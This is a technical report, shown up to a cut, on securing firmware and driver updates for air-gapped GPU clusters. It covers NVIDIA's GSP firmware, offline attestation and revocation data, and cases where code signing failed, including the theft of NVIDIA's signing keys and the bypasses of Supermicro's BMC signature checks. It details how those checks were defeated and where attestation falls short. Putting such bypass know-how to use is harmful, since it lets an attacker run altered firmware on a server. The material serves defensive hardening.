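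Many clusters will not be running R615 yet. It belongs to NVIDIA's New Feature Branch, which is mainly for people who want the latest features, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.78.08 Linux Driver Brings Vulkan Latency, Wayland Fixes* (2026). In August the latest production branch was still R595, according to Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 595.99 Linux Driver Improves Linux 7.0 Compatibility* (2026), and the Cisco configuration described earlier uses R580. These older series still include the closed modules for Hopper and earlier GPUs.

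### How the move into GSP-RM made this possible

NVIDIA's resource manager used to run entirely on the server's CPU, inside the kernel module. NVIDIA then split it into CPU-RM, which stays on the CPU, and GSP-RM, which runs on the GSP, according to a company note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

The two parts communicate by remote procedure call (RPC), in which one processor sends another a request to run a function and waits for the result. When a job needs low-level control of the chip, the kernel module sends GSP-RM a message with the name of the function and the data it needs. GSP-RM runs the function on the GPU and sends back a status. The kernel module still needs code to make the request, but it no longer needs the code that carries it out.

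NVIDIA says it chose this design for performance, because the GSP sits on the GPU and reaches the hardware's internals with less delay than the CPU (*Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*). Before it released the open modules, NVIDIA already used the GSP by default in the closed R470 driver, on what *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware* describes as a few select products, with more to follow. When it announced the open modules, NVIDIA wrote that a year of gradually introducing the GSP had made them possible.

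Airlie, a developer outside NVIDIA, told his audience that the company had moved its "secrets" to the GSP, and that the remaining kernel code was no longer secret and could be released under the MIT licence. Similarly, threedots.ovh said that with so much of the driver running on the GPU, NVIDIA could keep proprietary code out of the operating system's kernel without publishing it.

This is also why the open modules exclude older GPUs. They contain only the version of the driver that hands work to the GSP, which GPUs before Turing do not have. To publish a driver for those GPUs, NVIDIA would have had to publish the low-level code itself.

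NVIDIA had already published an open driver that does not need the GSP. This separate driver, nvgpu, is used for its Tegra chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU for embedded devices. threedots.ovh lists four discrete GPUs that nvgpu also supports, including GV100, a Volta chip, and GA100, the chip in the A100 accelerator, though NVIDIA does not distribute the firmware nvgpu would need to run them. An open driver without the GSP was therefore technically possible, but NVIDIA chose not to open its main code base in that form.

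### What the file sizes show

The best-known attempt to measure how much of NVIDIA's driver moved into firmware is threedots.ovh's 2022 comparison of file sizes. The core object of the closed kernel module was 44 MB, the equivalent object compiled from the open source was 6.3 MB, and the GSP firmware in the same driver series was 39 MB. These sizes alone don't establish that NVIDIA opened about a seventh of its driver and moved the rest onto the GPU.

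The numbers do not support that, because some of the 38 MB difference is old hardware support and other firmware. The closed object supported GPUs back to Maxwell and could run without the GSP, so it held a good deal of code that the open module does not need. It also contained firmware for the GPU's other processors, which never ran on the CPU.

The firmware file is also mostly data. threedots.ovh lists its main block of executable code at about 9.7 MB and one block of data at about 29 MB. The 9.7 MB is a better comparison for the open module's 6.3 MB than the whole file is, although the two contain code for different types of processor and the 6.3 MB may include data as well. It suggests that the GPU runs at least as much closed driver code as the published module contains. File size doesn't show which functions are in the firmware and which are in the module, and that matters more for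 security.

Nouveau's users received the same firmware in November 2023, when Linux 6.7 added support for it. The files for three GPU generations came to 62 MB, according to Phoronix. AMD also depends on closed firmware, and its whole folder in the same collection was 80 MB and covered about a decade of GPUs. NVIDIA does not keep the interface to GSP-RM stable between driver versions, so Nouveau's developers had to write for one version, R535, and would need another set of files for each newer version they moved to.

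### What an isolated operator gains

Under NVIDIA's procedure for compiling the open modules, an operator installs the driver package without its kernel modules, then builds them from the published source. NVIDIA offers that source as a single archive as well as on GitHub, so someone can carry the driver package and the archive into the cluster and build there without connecting to NVIDIA. This is worth doing because the open modules in NVIDIA's installer are precompiled, and an operator who uses those is trusting NVIDIA that they match the source.

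The operator can then sign the result, and Linux can refuse to load any kernel module that lacks a signature from an approved key. Customers could already sign the closed module, because they assembled it on their own machines, but their signature showed only that they had accepted NVIDIA's object file. With the open module, an operator can reserve its signing key for code that someone has reviewed and built.

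Patching may be the most useful gain. Because the parts of the driver must match, an operator who installs a newer module must also install new closed binaries. But if a flaw lies entirely in the open module, the operator can copy the fix into the version it already runs and rebuild only that module. This works only if the fix doesn't change the messages between the module and GSP-RM.

The source also lets an operator log what passes between the server and the GPU, as Gu and colleagues did, but such a log may not show what went wrong inside the GSP. In the forum thread *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a user reported an error in which the driver sent GSP-RM a request to run a function called FREE and received no response after four seconds. The log showed only the function's name and the length of the wait. The user tried to turn the GSP off, but the setting had no effect.

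Reviewing the code is harder than in an ordinary open-source project. NVIDIA generates each release as a snapshot of an internal code base shared between operating systems, and outside contributions may not appear as separate changes. A reviewer who has approved one version therefore has to compare it with the next as a whole, without a record of who changed each line or why. NVIDIA also said in 2022 that the code did not follow the Linux kernel's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion in the kernel. The kernel's maintainers have not reviewed it as they do their own drivers.

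The GitHub repository that holds the open modules also contains binary images of the small boot loaders that help start the GSP. NVIDIA extracted them from there when it supplied firmware for Nouveau, according to a note quoted by Phoronix. Someone who builds the module from "source" is still handling closed code, even without counting GSP-RM.

Linux distributions can also now include the module in their standard kernels without legal risk, according to heise online's *Nvidia prefers open source Linux kernel drivers from now on*, though some avoid doing so because it makes the kernel harder to maintain. Heise online expected little improvement for users who report crashes to the kernel's own developers.

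| Component | Source published? | Can the operator compile it? | Can the operator run a changed version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open kernel modules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boot loaders for the GSP | No, only binary images | No | No, they need NVIDIA's signature |
| GSP-RM | No | No | No, it needs NVIDIA's signature |
| CUDA driver library and cuBLAS | No | No | Technically yes, since the GPU does not check them |

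The CUDA libraries differ from the firmware because they run on the CPU, and the operator controls what the CPU runs.

### What NVIDIA has kept closed

NVIDIA said in its 2022 announcement that the source of its user-space drivers, such as CUDA, remained closed. Two years later, when a forum user asked whether NVIDIA would open more of its code, an NVIDIA engineer was "not aware of any plans" to publish other parts of the GPU driver stack, according to NVIDIA's record of the exchange. That is weaker than a refusal, since one engineer may not know of every plan. In August 2025, cypherpunks2 saw no sign that NVIDIA would even consider opening the CUDA libraries.

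The changes since then have concerned the kernel modules. Neither NVIDIA's list of changes for R615 nor Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 620.70.06 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series* (2026), which is mostly about displays and games, mentions source for any other component. NVIDIA has also helped Nouveau by hiring Ben Skeggs, one of its lead maintainers, a few months before announcing R560, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Shifts Gears* reported. The NVIDIA engineer called the company's help "pretty modest" and said that its closed user-space software could not run on Nouveau. An operator who needs CUDA therefore still needs NVIDIA's kernel module or a compatible replacement, such as the reverse-engineered nvdriver described in Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026).

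One fix in R615 gives a sense of how much the closed libraries can do. NVIDIA found a rare fault on Blackwell GPUs that could make some programs compute wrong results. It arose when a program's threads split onto different paths, split again, and then failed to rejoin properly. By default, R615 spends up to 15 seconds recompiling affected code when a program starts, then patches the rest while the program runs. Users control this through a CUDA environment variable, which suggests that the closed user-space driver does the recompiling and patching.

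The repair is better than wrong results, but it means that closed software on the server rewrites the operator's GPU programs, and someone who had read only the kernel module might never know. It could also conflict with the SL5 draft's rule on signed accelerator code, because a program that the driver has altered would no longer match its signature. According to NVIDIA, programs built with version 13.2.2 or later of its compiler do not have the fault, so an operator under the SL5 rules would probably have to recompile everything with one of those versions before signing it.

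### Real progress or a relocation of secrets

NVIDIA and the companies that package Linux present the opening as real progress, and for the server's operating system it is. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a kernel module can take over the whole machine, and operators can now inspect NVIDIA's modules for such flaws and fix them. Because the closed code has left the kernel, operators can also restrict it with the server's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of the server's memory that a device can reach. The IOMMU can restrict a GPU whose firmware misbehaves, but it could not restrict a closed module running on the CPU with full privileges.

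cypherpunks2 argues that NVIDIA could open its driver without revealing anything new about the GPU's inner workings because it had first moved its secrets into the GSP firmware. The GSP was in use before the source came out, which fits this account but doesn't establish the motive. Airlie's timeline puts the first GPUs with a GSP in 2018, four years before the release, and NVIDIA's performance argument is also plausible. The claim that the release revealed nothing new is slightly overstated. NVIDIA offered the published code to Nouveau as a reference, and about 18 months later Nouveau's developers had reclocking on recent GPUs. However, they had learned how to request clock changes through GSP-RM and still could not change the clock speed directly.

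The sceptics could make a stronger case on one point, because operators have lost control over the part of the driver that moved into the GSP firmware, even though they can read more of the driver than before. The old closed module ran on the operator's CPU, so a determined operator could alter the binary and load it. GSP-RM must be signed by NVIDIA, so operators cannot load an altered version. threedots.ovh described the GSP firmware as completely optional in the closed driver of 2022, whereas the open driver cannot work without it.

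The code NVIDIA has opened since 2022 clearly helps operators who are worried about a compromised operating system. It helps much less with protecting model weights, because the weights pass through the closed CUDA libraries and then sit in GPU memory that GSP-RM manages.

The H20 is a Hopper GPU, so the source of its kernel module was already public when the Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over the chip in July 2025. Anyone could have searched that code for a kill switch, but finding nothing would not have ruled one out in GSP-RM or the boot firmware. A kill switch that has to survive a change of driver would more likely be in the boot firmware or the chip itself.

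## Verifying updates and firmware without a network connection

The operator of an isolated cluster checks closed firmware twice. Before anyone carries a package into the cluster, the operator checks that it came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed it. After installation, the operator checks that the device is running the expected firmware.

An operator needs to verify both the update package and the firmware on the GPU. Even if the package is genuine, the update may have failed halfway, or an intruder may have rewritten the GPU's flash chip earlier. Checking only the GPU's firmware could miss a forged package that installed hostile software for the server's CPU.

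### Checking a package before import

DGX servers normally download their updates from NVIDIA. For isolated servers, NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Installations* describes how to use a connected Ubuntu machine to copy the NVIDIA and Ubuntu package repositories onto a portable drive. The copy can take up to 250 GB. The operator then attaches the drive to the isolated server and configures apt, Ubuntu's package manager, to read from it. This works only for upgrades within one major release of NVIDIA's operating system.

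apt can check the packages without a connection. The owner of each repository signs an index, which contains hashes of the package lists, and those lists contain a hash of every package. A server that already has the right public key will notice a change to any package, whether it happened on the download site, on the connected machine or on the drive. It won't necessarily notice that the whole drive is a year old, because an old index still has a valid signature unless its owner gave it an expiry date.

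The public key has to come from somewhere other than the drive, because an attacker who can replace the packages can also sign the replacements and put a matching key next to them. NVIDIA's *Importing Artifacts into the Air-Gapped Environment*, a guide to loading software into an isolated cluster, has no step for checking a signature or a hash. For one GPU diagnostic package, the guide uses dpkg, a lower-level tool that does not check the repository's signature. It then copies a file of public keys from the installed package into the server's key directory, so a forged package could introduce a forged key. Operators can add the missing checks themselves.

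### How an H100 checks its own firmware

The GPU checks its firmware again each time it starts. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for the H100 from the open kernel module's code and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

| Part | What it is | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust | A Microchip CEC1736 controller, separate from the GPU chip and not present on every board | Nothing earlier in the sequence |
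| FSP boot ROM | Start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the GPU chip | Nothing earlier in the sequence |
| FSP firmware | The program that the Foundation Security Processor runs | Both the external root of trust and the FSP boot ROM |
| GSP-FMC (First Mutable Code) | The first replaceable program that the GSP runs | The FSP |
| GSP-RM | The resource manager, which then runs the GPU | GSP-FMC |

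The kernel module starts the last two stages. It takes GSP-FMC and GSP-RM from the files that came with the driver and places them in ordinary server memory. It then sends the FSP a message with GSP-FMC's location, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, checks its signature and lets it start. GSP-FMC sets aside some GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it, checks the copy and starts it.

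An intruder who controls the server also controls the kernel module and the memory where the module puts these files. That should not be enough to run altered firmware, because the GPU copies the files before checking them, and changing the originals after the check does not affect the copy. The intruder can still prevent the GPU from starting, but Gu and colleagues treat that kind of attack as out of scope.

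According to the NVIDIA engineer, the GSP starts SEC2, the processor that decrypts incoming data, but this happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. In the kernel module, they found code that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs. On the H100, the FSP does this, so operators of newer GPUs should not assume that the H100's startup order applies.

None of these checks needs a network connection, so secure boot works as well in an isolated cluster as anywhere else. But a successful GPU startup doesn't prove that every check worked, so the operator also needs attestation.

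### What the GPU reports about itself

For attestation, NVIDIA burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. This key is unique to the GPU and cannot be changed. When the GPU starts, it combines the key with measurements of its firmware to produce the Attestation Key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware produces a different Attestation Key, so an altered version cannot sign reports with the genuine version's key.

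The verifier must also confirm that the Attestation Key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. It does this using five certificates, each a signed statement of who or what holds a particular key.

1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the Attestation Key. The GPU signs it with the Device Identity Key.
2. The Device Identity Certificate identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA's Provisioner authority signs it.
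3. The Provisioner Certificate identifies that authority.
4. The Model Certificate links the Provisioner Certificate to the root.
5. The Root Certificate belongs to NVIDIA and is signed with its own key, so nothing above it can confirm it.

The GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity certificates, and the kernel module supplies the other three. Because an intruder may have altered the kernel module, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It checks the signatures up to the root, looks up whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and then requests the report.

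The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a firmware component or a setting, and a separate block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its RIM service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the VBIOS, the state of the hardware after start-up, settings that can change while the GPU runs, and the firmware the driver loads. The verifier uses the version identifiers to find one RIM file for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each file's certificates and signature, then compares the records with the values the files allow. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results the software can return, also includes whether secure boot and the GPU's debugging facilities are on.

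An old version with a known flaw can pass verification because the verifier looks up the RIM file for whatever version the GPU reports. NVIDIA published a genuine RIM file for that version too, so the hashes will match. The operator has to set a minimum version and compare the reported one against it.

This procedure is part of the GPU's encrypted mode, which reduces performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the speed of an eight-GPU B200 server with the mode on and off. Encryption slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3% and training by 10 to 13%. Inference software with unsuitable settings slowed by 30 to 40%. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

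Ten per cent of a large training cluster is a lot to give up for evidence about firmware. An operator could instead turn the mode on after each update, attest the GPUs and turn it off for training. However, a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, so the report would describe the GPU as it started before that reset, not as it started for training.

### Why attestation fails behind an air gap

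The usual attestation procedure contacts NVIDIA twice, to download the RIM files and to check for revoked certificates through OCSP. One user tried it on an H200 in an air-gapped environment, after following NVIDIA's guide to set up a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server. The attestation failed because the OCSP request timed out, so there may have been nothing wrong with the GPU. The user then found that NVIDIA's local verifier also needed both services.

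NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that a local verifier makes the comparison on the customer's machine but still gets the RIM and revocation data from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs through its Trust Authority service, which depends on NVIDIA for the same data. An operator who hosts a verifier doesn't need to send each report to an outside company, but still has to bring the reference data into the isolated cluster.

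RIM files are fairly easy to bring in because NVIDIA signs them, so a copy on a drive can be trusted as much as a download. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* for its attestation software shows how to read them from a local folder. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives the address where anyone can list the available files and the names under which to download them. According to its own notice, NVIDIA planned to require API keys for its attestation services from 15 August 2025 and to slow down requests without one, so the connected machine that collects the files should have a key.

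Revocation data is harder to supply offline. The *Configuration Guide* describes how to change the address of the OCSP service but doesn't describe a local folder for its responses. In the guide's complete example, the RIM files come from a folder while the OCSP client still contacts NVIDIA. An operator can put a server at a new address inside the cluster, but the verifier checks the signature on every response, so the server can only return responses that NVIDIA has already signed.

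### How quickly revocation data ages

An OCSP response states whether a certificate's status is good, revoked or unknown, and how long the response is valid. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, dated 11 September 2024, is valid for 24 hours. NVIDIA's software includes a cache for these responses but never keeps one after it expires, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*.

Every GPU has its own identity certificate, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs at least 10,000 answers. If they all last a day, someone has to bring a new set across the boundary daily, though the operator would rather open it rarely.

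An answer can also become wrong before it expires. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate an hour after signing an answer, copies of that answer still show the certificate as good. A standard published by the RFC Editor addresses this with a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends with its request and uses only once. An answer that contains the same number must be new, because a cached answer cannot contain a number that the verifier chose later.

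Caching is nevertheless a normal way to use OCSP. *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* allows services to prepare answers in advance and clients to store them. NVIDIA's software reports the nonce check and the signature check separately, and it accepts a policy written by the operator. That policy can accept a signed answer without a matching nonce, as long as its writers understand what protection they are giving up.

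NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers systems that use Trustee, a verifier that operators can host themselves and that releases decryption keys only after successful attestation. The template allows a local cache of NVIDIA's data, but attestation must fail if the data has expired. This is the safe choice for a connected data centre. In an isolated cluster, however, a late delivery of new data could stop servers from restarting, and staff under pressure might turn the check off altogether. A fixed grace period that the operator has chosen in advance seems better than that.

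The grace period can differ between certificates. An operator who bought its GPUs from NVIDIA and keeps them under guard faces fairly little risk from a revoked GPU certificate. A revoked RIM certificate is more worrying, because someone with the matching private key could add false measurements to the approved list. Many GPUs share the same RIM certificates, so the operator can refresh the revocation responses for those certificates often without carrying in thousands of others.

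NVIDIA could make these decisions easier by publishing a recommended refresh interval. In the feature request *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user who could find no documented caching strategy asked for an interval and for guidance on who should control the cache. Anyone who controls the cache can conceal that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, so the person who imports updates should probably not be the only one who maintains the cache.

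Staff could also carry the evidence out instead of carrying the revocation data in. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool says the verifier can read a GPU's evidence from a file. Staff could take that file to a connected machine, check it against current data and bring back the result. This avoids stale answers, but someone must inspect the files that leave the cluster. It also lets NVIDIA see which GPUs the operator is checking, since the privacy notice for the RIM service says that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and unique GPU identities.

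### Trust Outpost and its terms

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises NVIDIA system that stores RIM and OCSP data, and recommends it for air-gapped systems. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, and the public description does not explain how new data reaches an isolated installation or how long old data remains usable.

NVIDIA's licence terms, *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (2026), define Trust Outpost as software for deploying "a caching solution". A cache can store NVIDIA's responses, but they won't reflect revocations made since the last delivery, so Trust Outpost probably makes deliveries easier to manage without removing the need for them.

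Development use is free, and commercial use requires a paid licence. Customers must keep records of their production use for at least three years after the subscription, and NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect them, normally no more than once a year. An inspection could reveal the size of a cluster that its operator wants to keep secret.

Additional duties apply to companies that cache this data as part of a product for others, such as a contractor that runs isolated systems for a government. They must tell their users promptly when NVIDIA revokes something and publish how often they refresh the cache. Publishing the refresh interval is fair to users, but it also lets an attacker estimate how long a revoked certificate might keep working.

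### Network cards and management controllers

Network cards can attest to their firmware too. NVIDIA says its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 answer attestation requests over a server's internal management bus, as do the chip in its sixth-generation NVLink switches and the external root of trust. These devices use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for exchanging certificates and signed measurements. NVIDIA supplies the reference values and expects some customers to build their own verifiers.

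The reference values for these cards come in CoRIM, a newer and more compact format for reference manifests. NVIDIA publishes the ConnectX manifests together with the official firmware releases, so the operator can bring both into the cluster on the same drive. The example manifest for a ConnectX-7 on the IETF's wiki page contains a configuration version number, four hashes and, instead of the signing key's certificate, a web address for downloading it. A verifier in an isolated cluster cannot open that address, so the operator has to fetch the certificate beforehand, for instance from the site where NVIDIA offers its certificate chains and public keys.

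That certificate is valid until the end of 2039 and gives the address of a revocation list. A revocation list is a signed file that names all the certificates an authority has withdrawn. It suits an isolated cluster better than OCSP because one small file covers every certificate from that authority.

According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-8 reports more, including hashes of its main firmware, its security controller's firmware, and the settings that NVIDIA and the server maker chose. It also reports whether the card has used a debug token, which permits functions that are normally locked. The expected value in the manifest is no token, so a card left in debug mode should fail the comparison.

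The report also contains security version numbers, which support anti-rollback, the mechanism that stops a device from accepting older signed firmware. The manifest includes the current firmware's number but not the minimum the card will accept, so a card can match the manifest and still load an older version with a known flaw. To rule this out, an operator has to read the minimum from the report and check it separately.

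The BMC is not on NVIDIA's list of devices that answer attestation requests. Before import, an operator can check the package containing the BMC firmware against the signature or hash that NVIDIA supplies. After that, the operator relies on the server's own start-up checks and on the version number that the BMC displays, which compromised firmware could falsify. This is a serious gap because the BMC controls much of the server. A compromised BMC could also block a network card's attestation report, but it could not forge one without the card's private key.

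### One driver update from download to comparison

Suppose an operator wants to update H100 servers from driver 580.126.12 to 580.173.02. The new package contains new versions of GSP-FMC and GSP-RM.

1. The operator obtains NVIDIA's package-signing key separately from the package, for example from a server that is already in use. A second person compares its fingerprint, a short hash of the key, with a copy from another source. They do the same for the root certificates that the verifier will use. This rules out an attacker who replaces a package and its key together.

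2. On a checking machine outside the cluster, staff verify the signature on the repository's index and the hash of the package. This rules out changes by anyone who does not have NVIDIA's signing key. If another organisation has downloaded the same version, comparing hashes with it would also reveal a package that someone had prepared for this operator alone.

3. Staff confirm that the version really is 580.173.02, that it is newer than the installed one, and that NVIDIA has not withdrawn it. They also look for the matching RIM file, which under NVIDIA's naming pattern would be NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_580.173.02. This rules out an old package with a known flaw, which would have passed the signature check.

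4. The operator installs the package on a single server that holds no valuable weights. When the GPUs start, the FSP and GSP-FMC check the new firmware, which rules out most changes that someone made after the import. A test on one server also shows whether the update works with the rest of the software. It does not make the update safe, but it limits the damage if something goes wrong.

5. A verifier on a different machine generates a new nonce and sends it to the server, and each GPU includes it in its signed report. NVIDIA's command-line tool lets the operator supply this number, NVIDIA's list of options shows. The nonce rules out a report that an intruder recorded before changing the firmware. The verifier also compares each GPU's identity with the operator's inventory, so that the server cannot pass off a report from some other GPU as its own.

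6. The verifier compares the measurements with the RIM files for the new driver and the installed VBIOS. This rules out an update that left the old firmware in place, an altered VBIOS and unexpected hardware settings. The operator then updates the other servers and repeats the last two steps on each, because a report from one GPU is no evidence about another.

The GPU's nonce and the OCSP nonce are easy to confuse. The operator can always send the GPU a new nonce, because the GPU and the verifier are both inside the air gap. Only the revocation service, which receives the OCSP nonce, is out of reach. An isolated operator can therefore get fresh evidence of what a GPU is running, even when the operator's information about revoked certificates is weeks old.

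### When a repair looks like tampering

A mismatch can result from a legitimate repair rather than an attack. NVIDIA published an advisory about Hopper GPUs that failed attestation after such a repair. These GPUs use HBM3, a type of fast memory that sits next to the processor. When diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA's repair mechanism can permanently disable the channel by burning a fuse, which saves the customer from returning the GPU. The GPU works normally afterwards, but the repair changes its hardware measurements, and drivers before r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as valid.

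NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends an upgrade. Customers who can't upgrade yet can show the advisory to their security teams to explain the failures. This is a small nuisance on a connected server, but operators of isolated clusters are more likely to be running an old driver and may not have the advisory inside the cluster when the failures occur.

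Staff could also use the advisory to explain away any mismatch on those versions, including one that an attacker caused. It is better to check which measurements differ and whether the diagnostic records show a memory repair on that GPU. One of NVIDIA's documented result formats lists the mismatched records. If a firmware hash differs as well as a hardware setting, a repaired memory channel alone does not explain the mismatch.

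NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers to stop using a device or software whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked and to get a replacement. Getting a replacement into an air-gapped cluster may take a while, which is another reason to keep the revocation data for the most important certificates up to date.

### What a match proves

NVIDIA writes that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A successful check supports the claim that the components the GPU measures are authentic and unmodified. It cannot show that they operate as intended, because the RIM files contain only hashes.

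In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still succeeded after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel module directly. The operator has to check the module and the CUDA libraries with the server's own tools, such as the CPU's attestation features or a Linux function that verifies files before use.

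A match is still useful against a vendor that the operator does not fully trust. NVIDIA could sign a special version of GSP-RM for one customer, but its hash would differ from the one in other customers' RIM file. To hide this, NVIDIA would have to give that customer a different RIM file or falsify the GPU's report. A different RIM file would be hard to conceal if operators compared theirs with one another.

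Comparing files does not help if every customer receives the same bad firmware. If NVIDIA signed a version of GSP-RM with a serious flaw or a backdoor and listed its hash as usual, the update in the example would pass all six steps.

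## When valid signatures were not enough

Vendor trust works only if several conditions hold at once. The vendor must keep its signing keys secret and sign only the code its developers wrote. The device must check the right bytes against a signature that nobody can forge, and its reports must describe the machine the operator thinks they describe. Each of these conditions has failed in a real product since 2019. None of the cases below involved anyone putting hostile firmware on an NVIDIA GPU, so they show how signing can fail but not how often.

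### Stolen keys: NVIDIA and Lapsus$

NVIDIA learned on 23 February 2022 that intruders had reached its systems, according to a company statement that the security firm Deepwatch quotes. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and published some of it. SecurityWeek's Ionut Arghire reported that the thieves had the credentials of about 71,300 employees and two code-signing certificates. The certificates came with the private keys needed to produce signatures. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) reports that by early March attackers had used them to sign remote-control tools, password stealers and backdoors.

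Both certificates had expired. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Signatures made before a certificate expires normally remain valid, so that programs keep working afterward. Signers usually add a third-party timestamp to show that they signed before the expiry date. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows required this timestamp only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015.

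Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* contains an exception with the same cut-off date. Windows 10 normally loads a new kernel driver only if Microsoft has signed it. It also accepts a driver signed with a certificate from before that date, if the certificate leads back to an authority that Microsoft supports. Because the exception depends on the certificate's age, not the driver's, malware written in 2022 could qualify.

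Lapsus$ was far weaker than the attacker in the SL5 draft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official US inquiry, describes a loosely organised group that included several juveniles. Groups of this kind bought stolen passwords and took over phone numbers to intercept login codes. Lapsus$ did not rely on previously unknown software flaws. The board asked how companies breached by such groups would fare against a well-resourced state. A vendor would probably fail to protect its signing keys from such a state unless it kept them on separate hardware that an ordinary employee account cannot reach.

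An isolated site whose staff never heard of the theft would have kept accepting signatures made with the stolen keys. Linux servers have the same weakness, since apt trusts a repository key until someone removes it from the server. Each delivery to an isolated cluster should therefore include a list of keys that vendors have withdrawn, and someone has to remove or block those keys on the cluster's machines.

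Reports of the theft mention certificates for Windows software but not the keys for GPU firmware. If the thieves had taken those keys too, they could have signed a hostile GSP-RM that passed both the import check and the GPU's own start-up check. Attestation would probably still have caught it, unless the thieves also had the key that signs RIM files. This is a good reason to attest every GPU after an update, even when the package's signature is valid.

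The usual remedy for a stolen key is key rotation, in which the vendor starts signing with a new key and devices stop accepting the old one. Microsoft has since gone further, and its *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates* announces that the company no longer accepts this older way of signing drivers and will revoke certificates that break its rules. Rotation is harder for firmware because the manufacturer has to build a spare key and a way to disable the old one into the chip before selling it. Anti-rollback does not help, since a thief with the key can give hostile firmware any version number.

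### Faulty checking: Supermicro's management controllers

In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro issued fixes for three flaws in its BMC firmware. NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, had discovered them. One flaw let an attacker with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware, even though the BMC checked a signature first. In September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that the security firm Binarly had found a way around that fix, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

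Both flaws came from the same design error. Before an update, the BMC hashes the signed parts of the new firmware and checks the result against Supermicro's signature. It reads which parts are signed from a table inside the uploaded file. Anyone who altered the firmware could also alter this table, so that the BMC correctly verified Supermicro's signature over genuine material but installed different code.

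The Hacker News (2025) gives the two flaws severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10. These medium scores make sense for an attack that requires administrator access, but they understate the resulting damage, because firmware installed this way survives restarts and can give access to the server's main operating system. In MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of the second flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as total and lists no exploitation.

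The second flaw affected a motherboard that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust for its BMC. The board still ran Binarly's altered operating-system kernel, because the start-up check covered only the bootloader, the small program that starts everything else. Binarly had earlier found that parts of this check relied on test keys. Supermicro had replied that a further step checked the firmware against production keys, but Binarly had now defeated that kind of step.

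*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly got around Supermicro's next fixes too, and how Supermicro released a third round in January 2026, more than a year after the first. Binarly reviewed that round and found that it works. The updated check also rejects older firmware, but only because the older files use a layout it no longer allows. Enforcing a minimum version number would prevent rollback more reliably, since it would not depend on the layout.

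Two weaknesses remained on the boards Binarly examined. Supermicro had not rotated its signing keys, so the old vulnerable versions still had valid signatures. On one board, the earlier checks had run in a protected environment, but the new ones ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already had full control of the BMC might be able to skip them.

An offline check before import would have caught an altered file, because its hash would differ from the one Supermicro gave for the genuine file. Ivanov recommends this comparison. The check would not have stopped an intruder already inside the cluster from uploading the file straight to a BMC. Attestation would not have helped either if the BMC could not produce a signed report. That leaves strict control over who can log in to the BMC.

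### Weak cryptography: AMD's microcode

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a CPU that controls how the CPU carries out ordinary machine instructions. CPU makers issue microcode updates to repair faults, and the CPU checks an update's signature before loading it. In September 2024, five Google researchers reported to AMD a flaw in this check on its EPYC processors, which run many GPU servers. Google called the flaw EntrySign.

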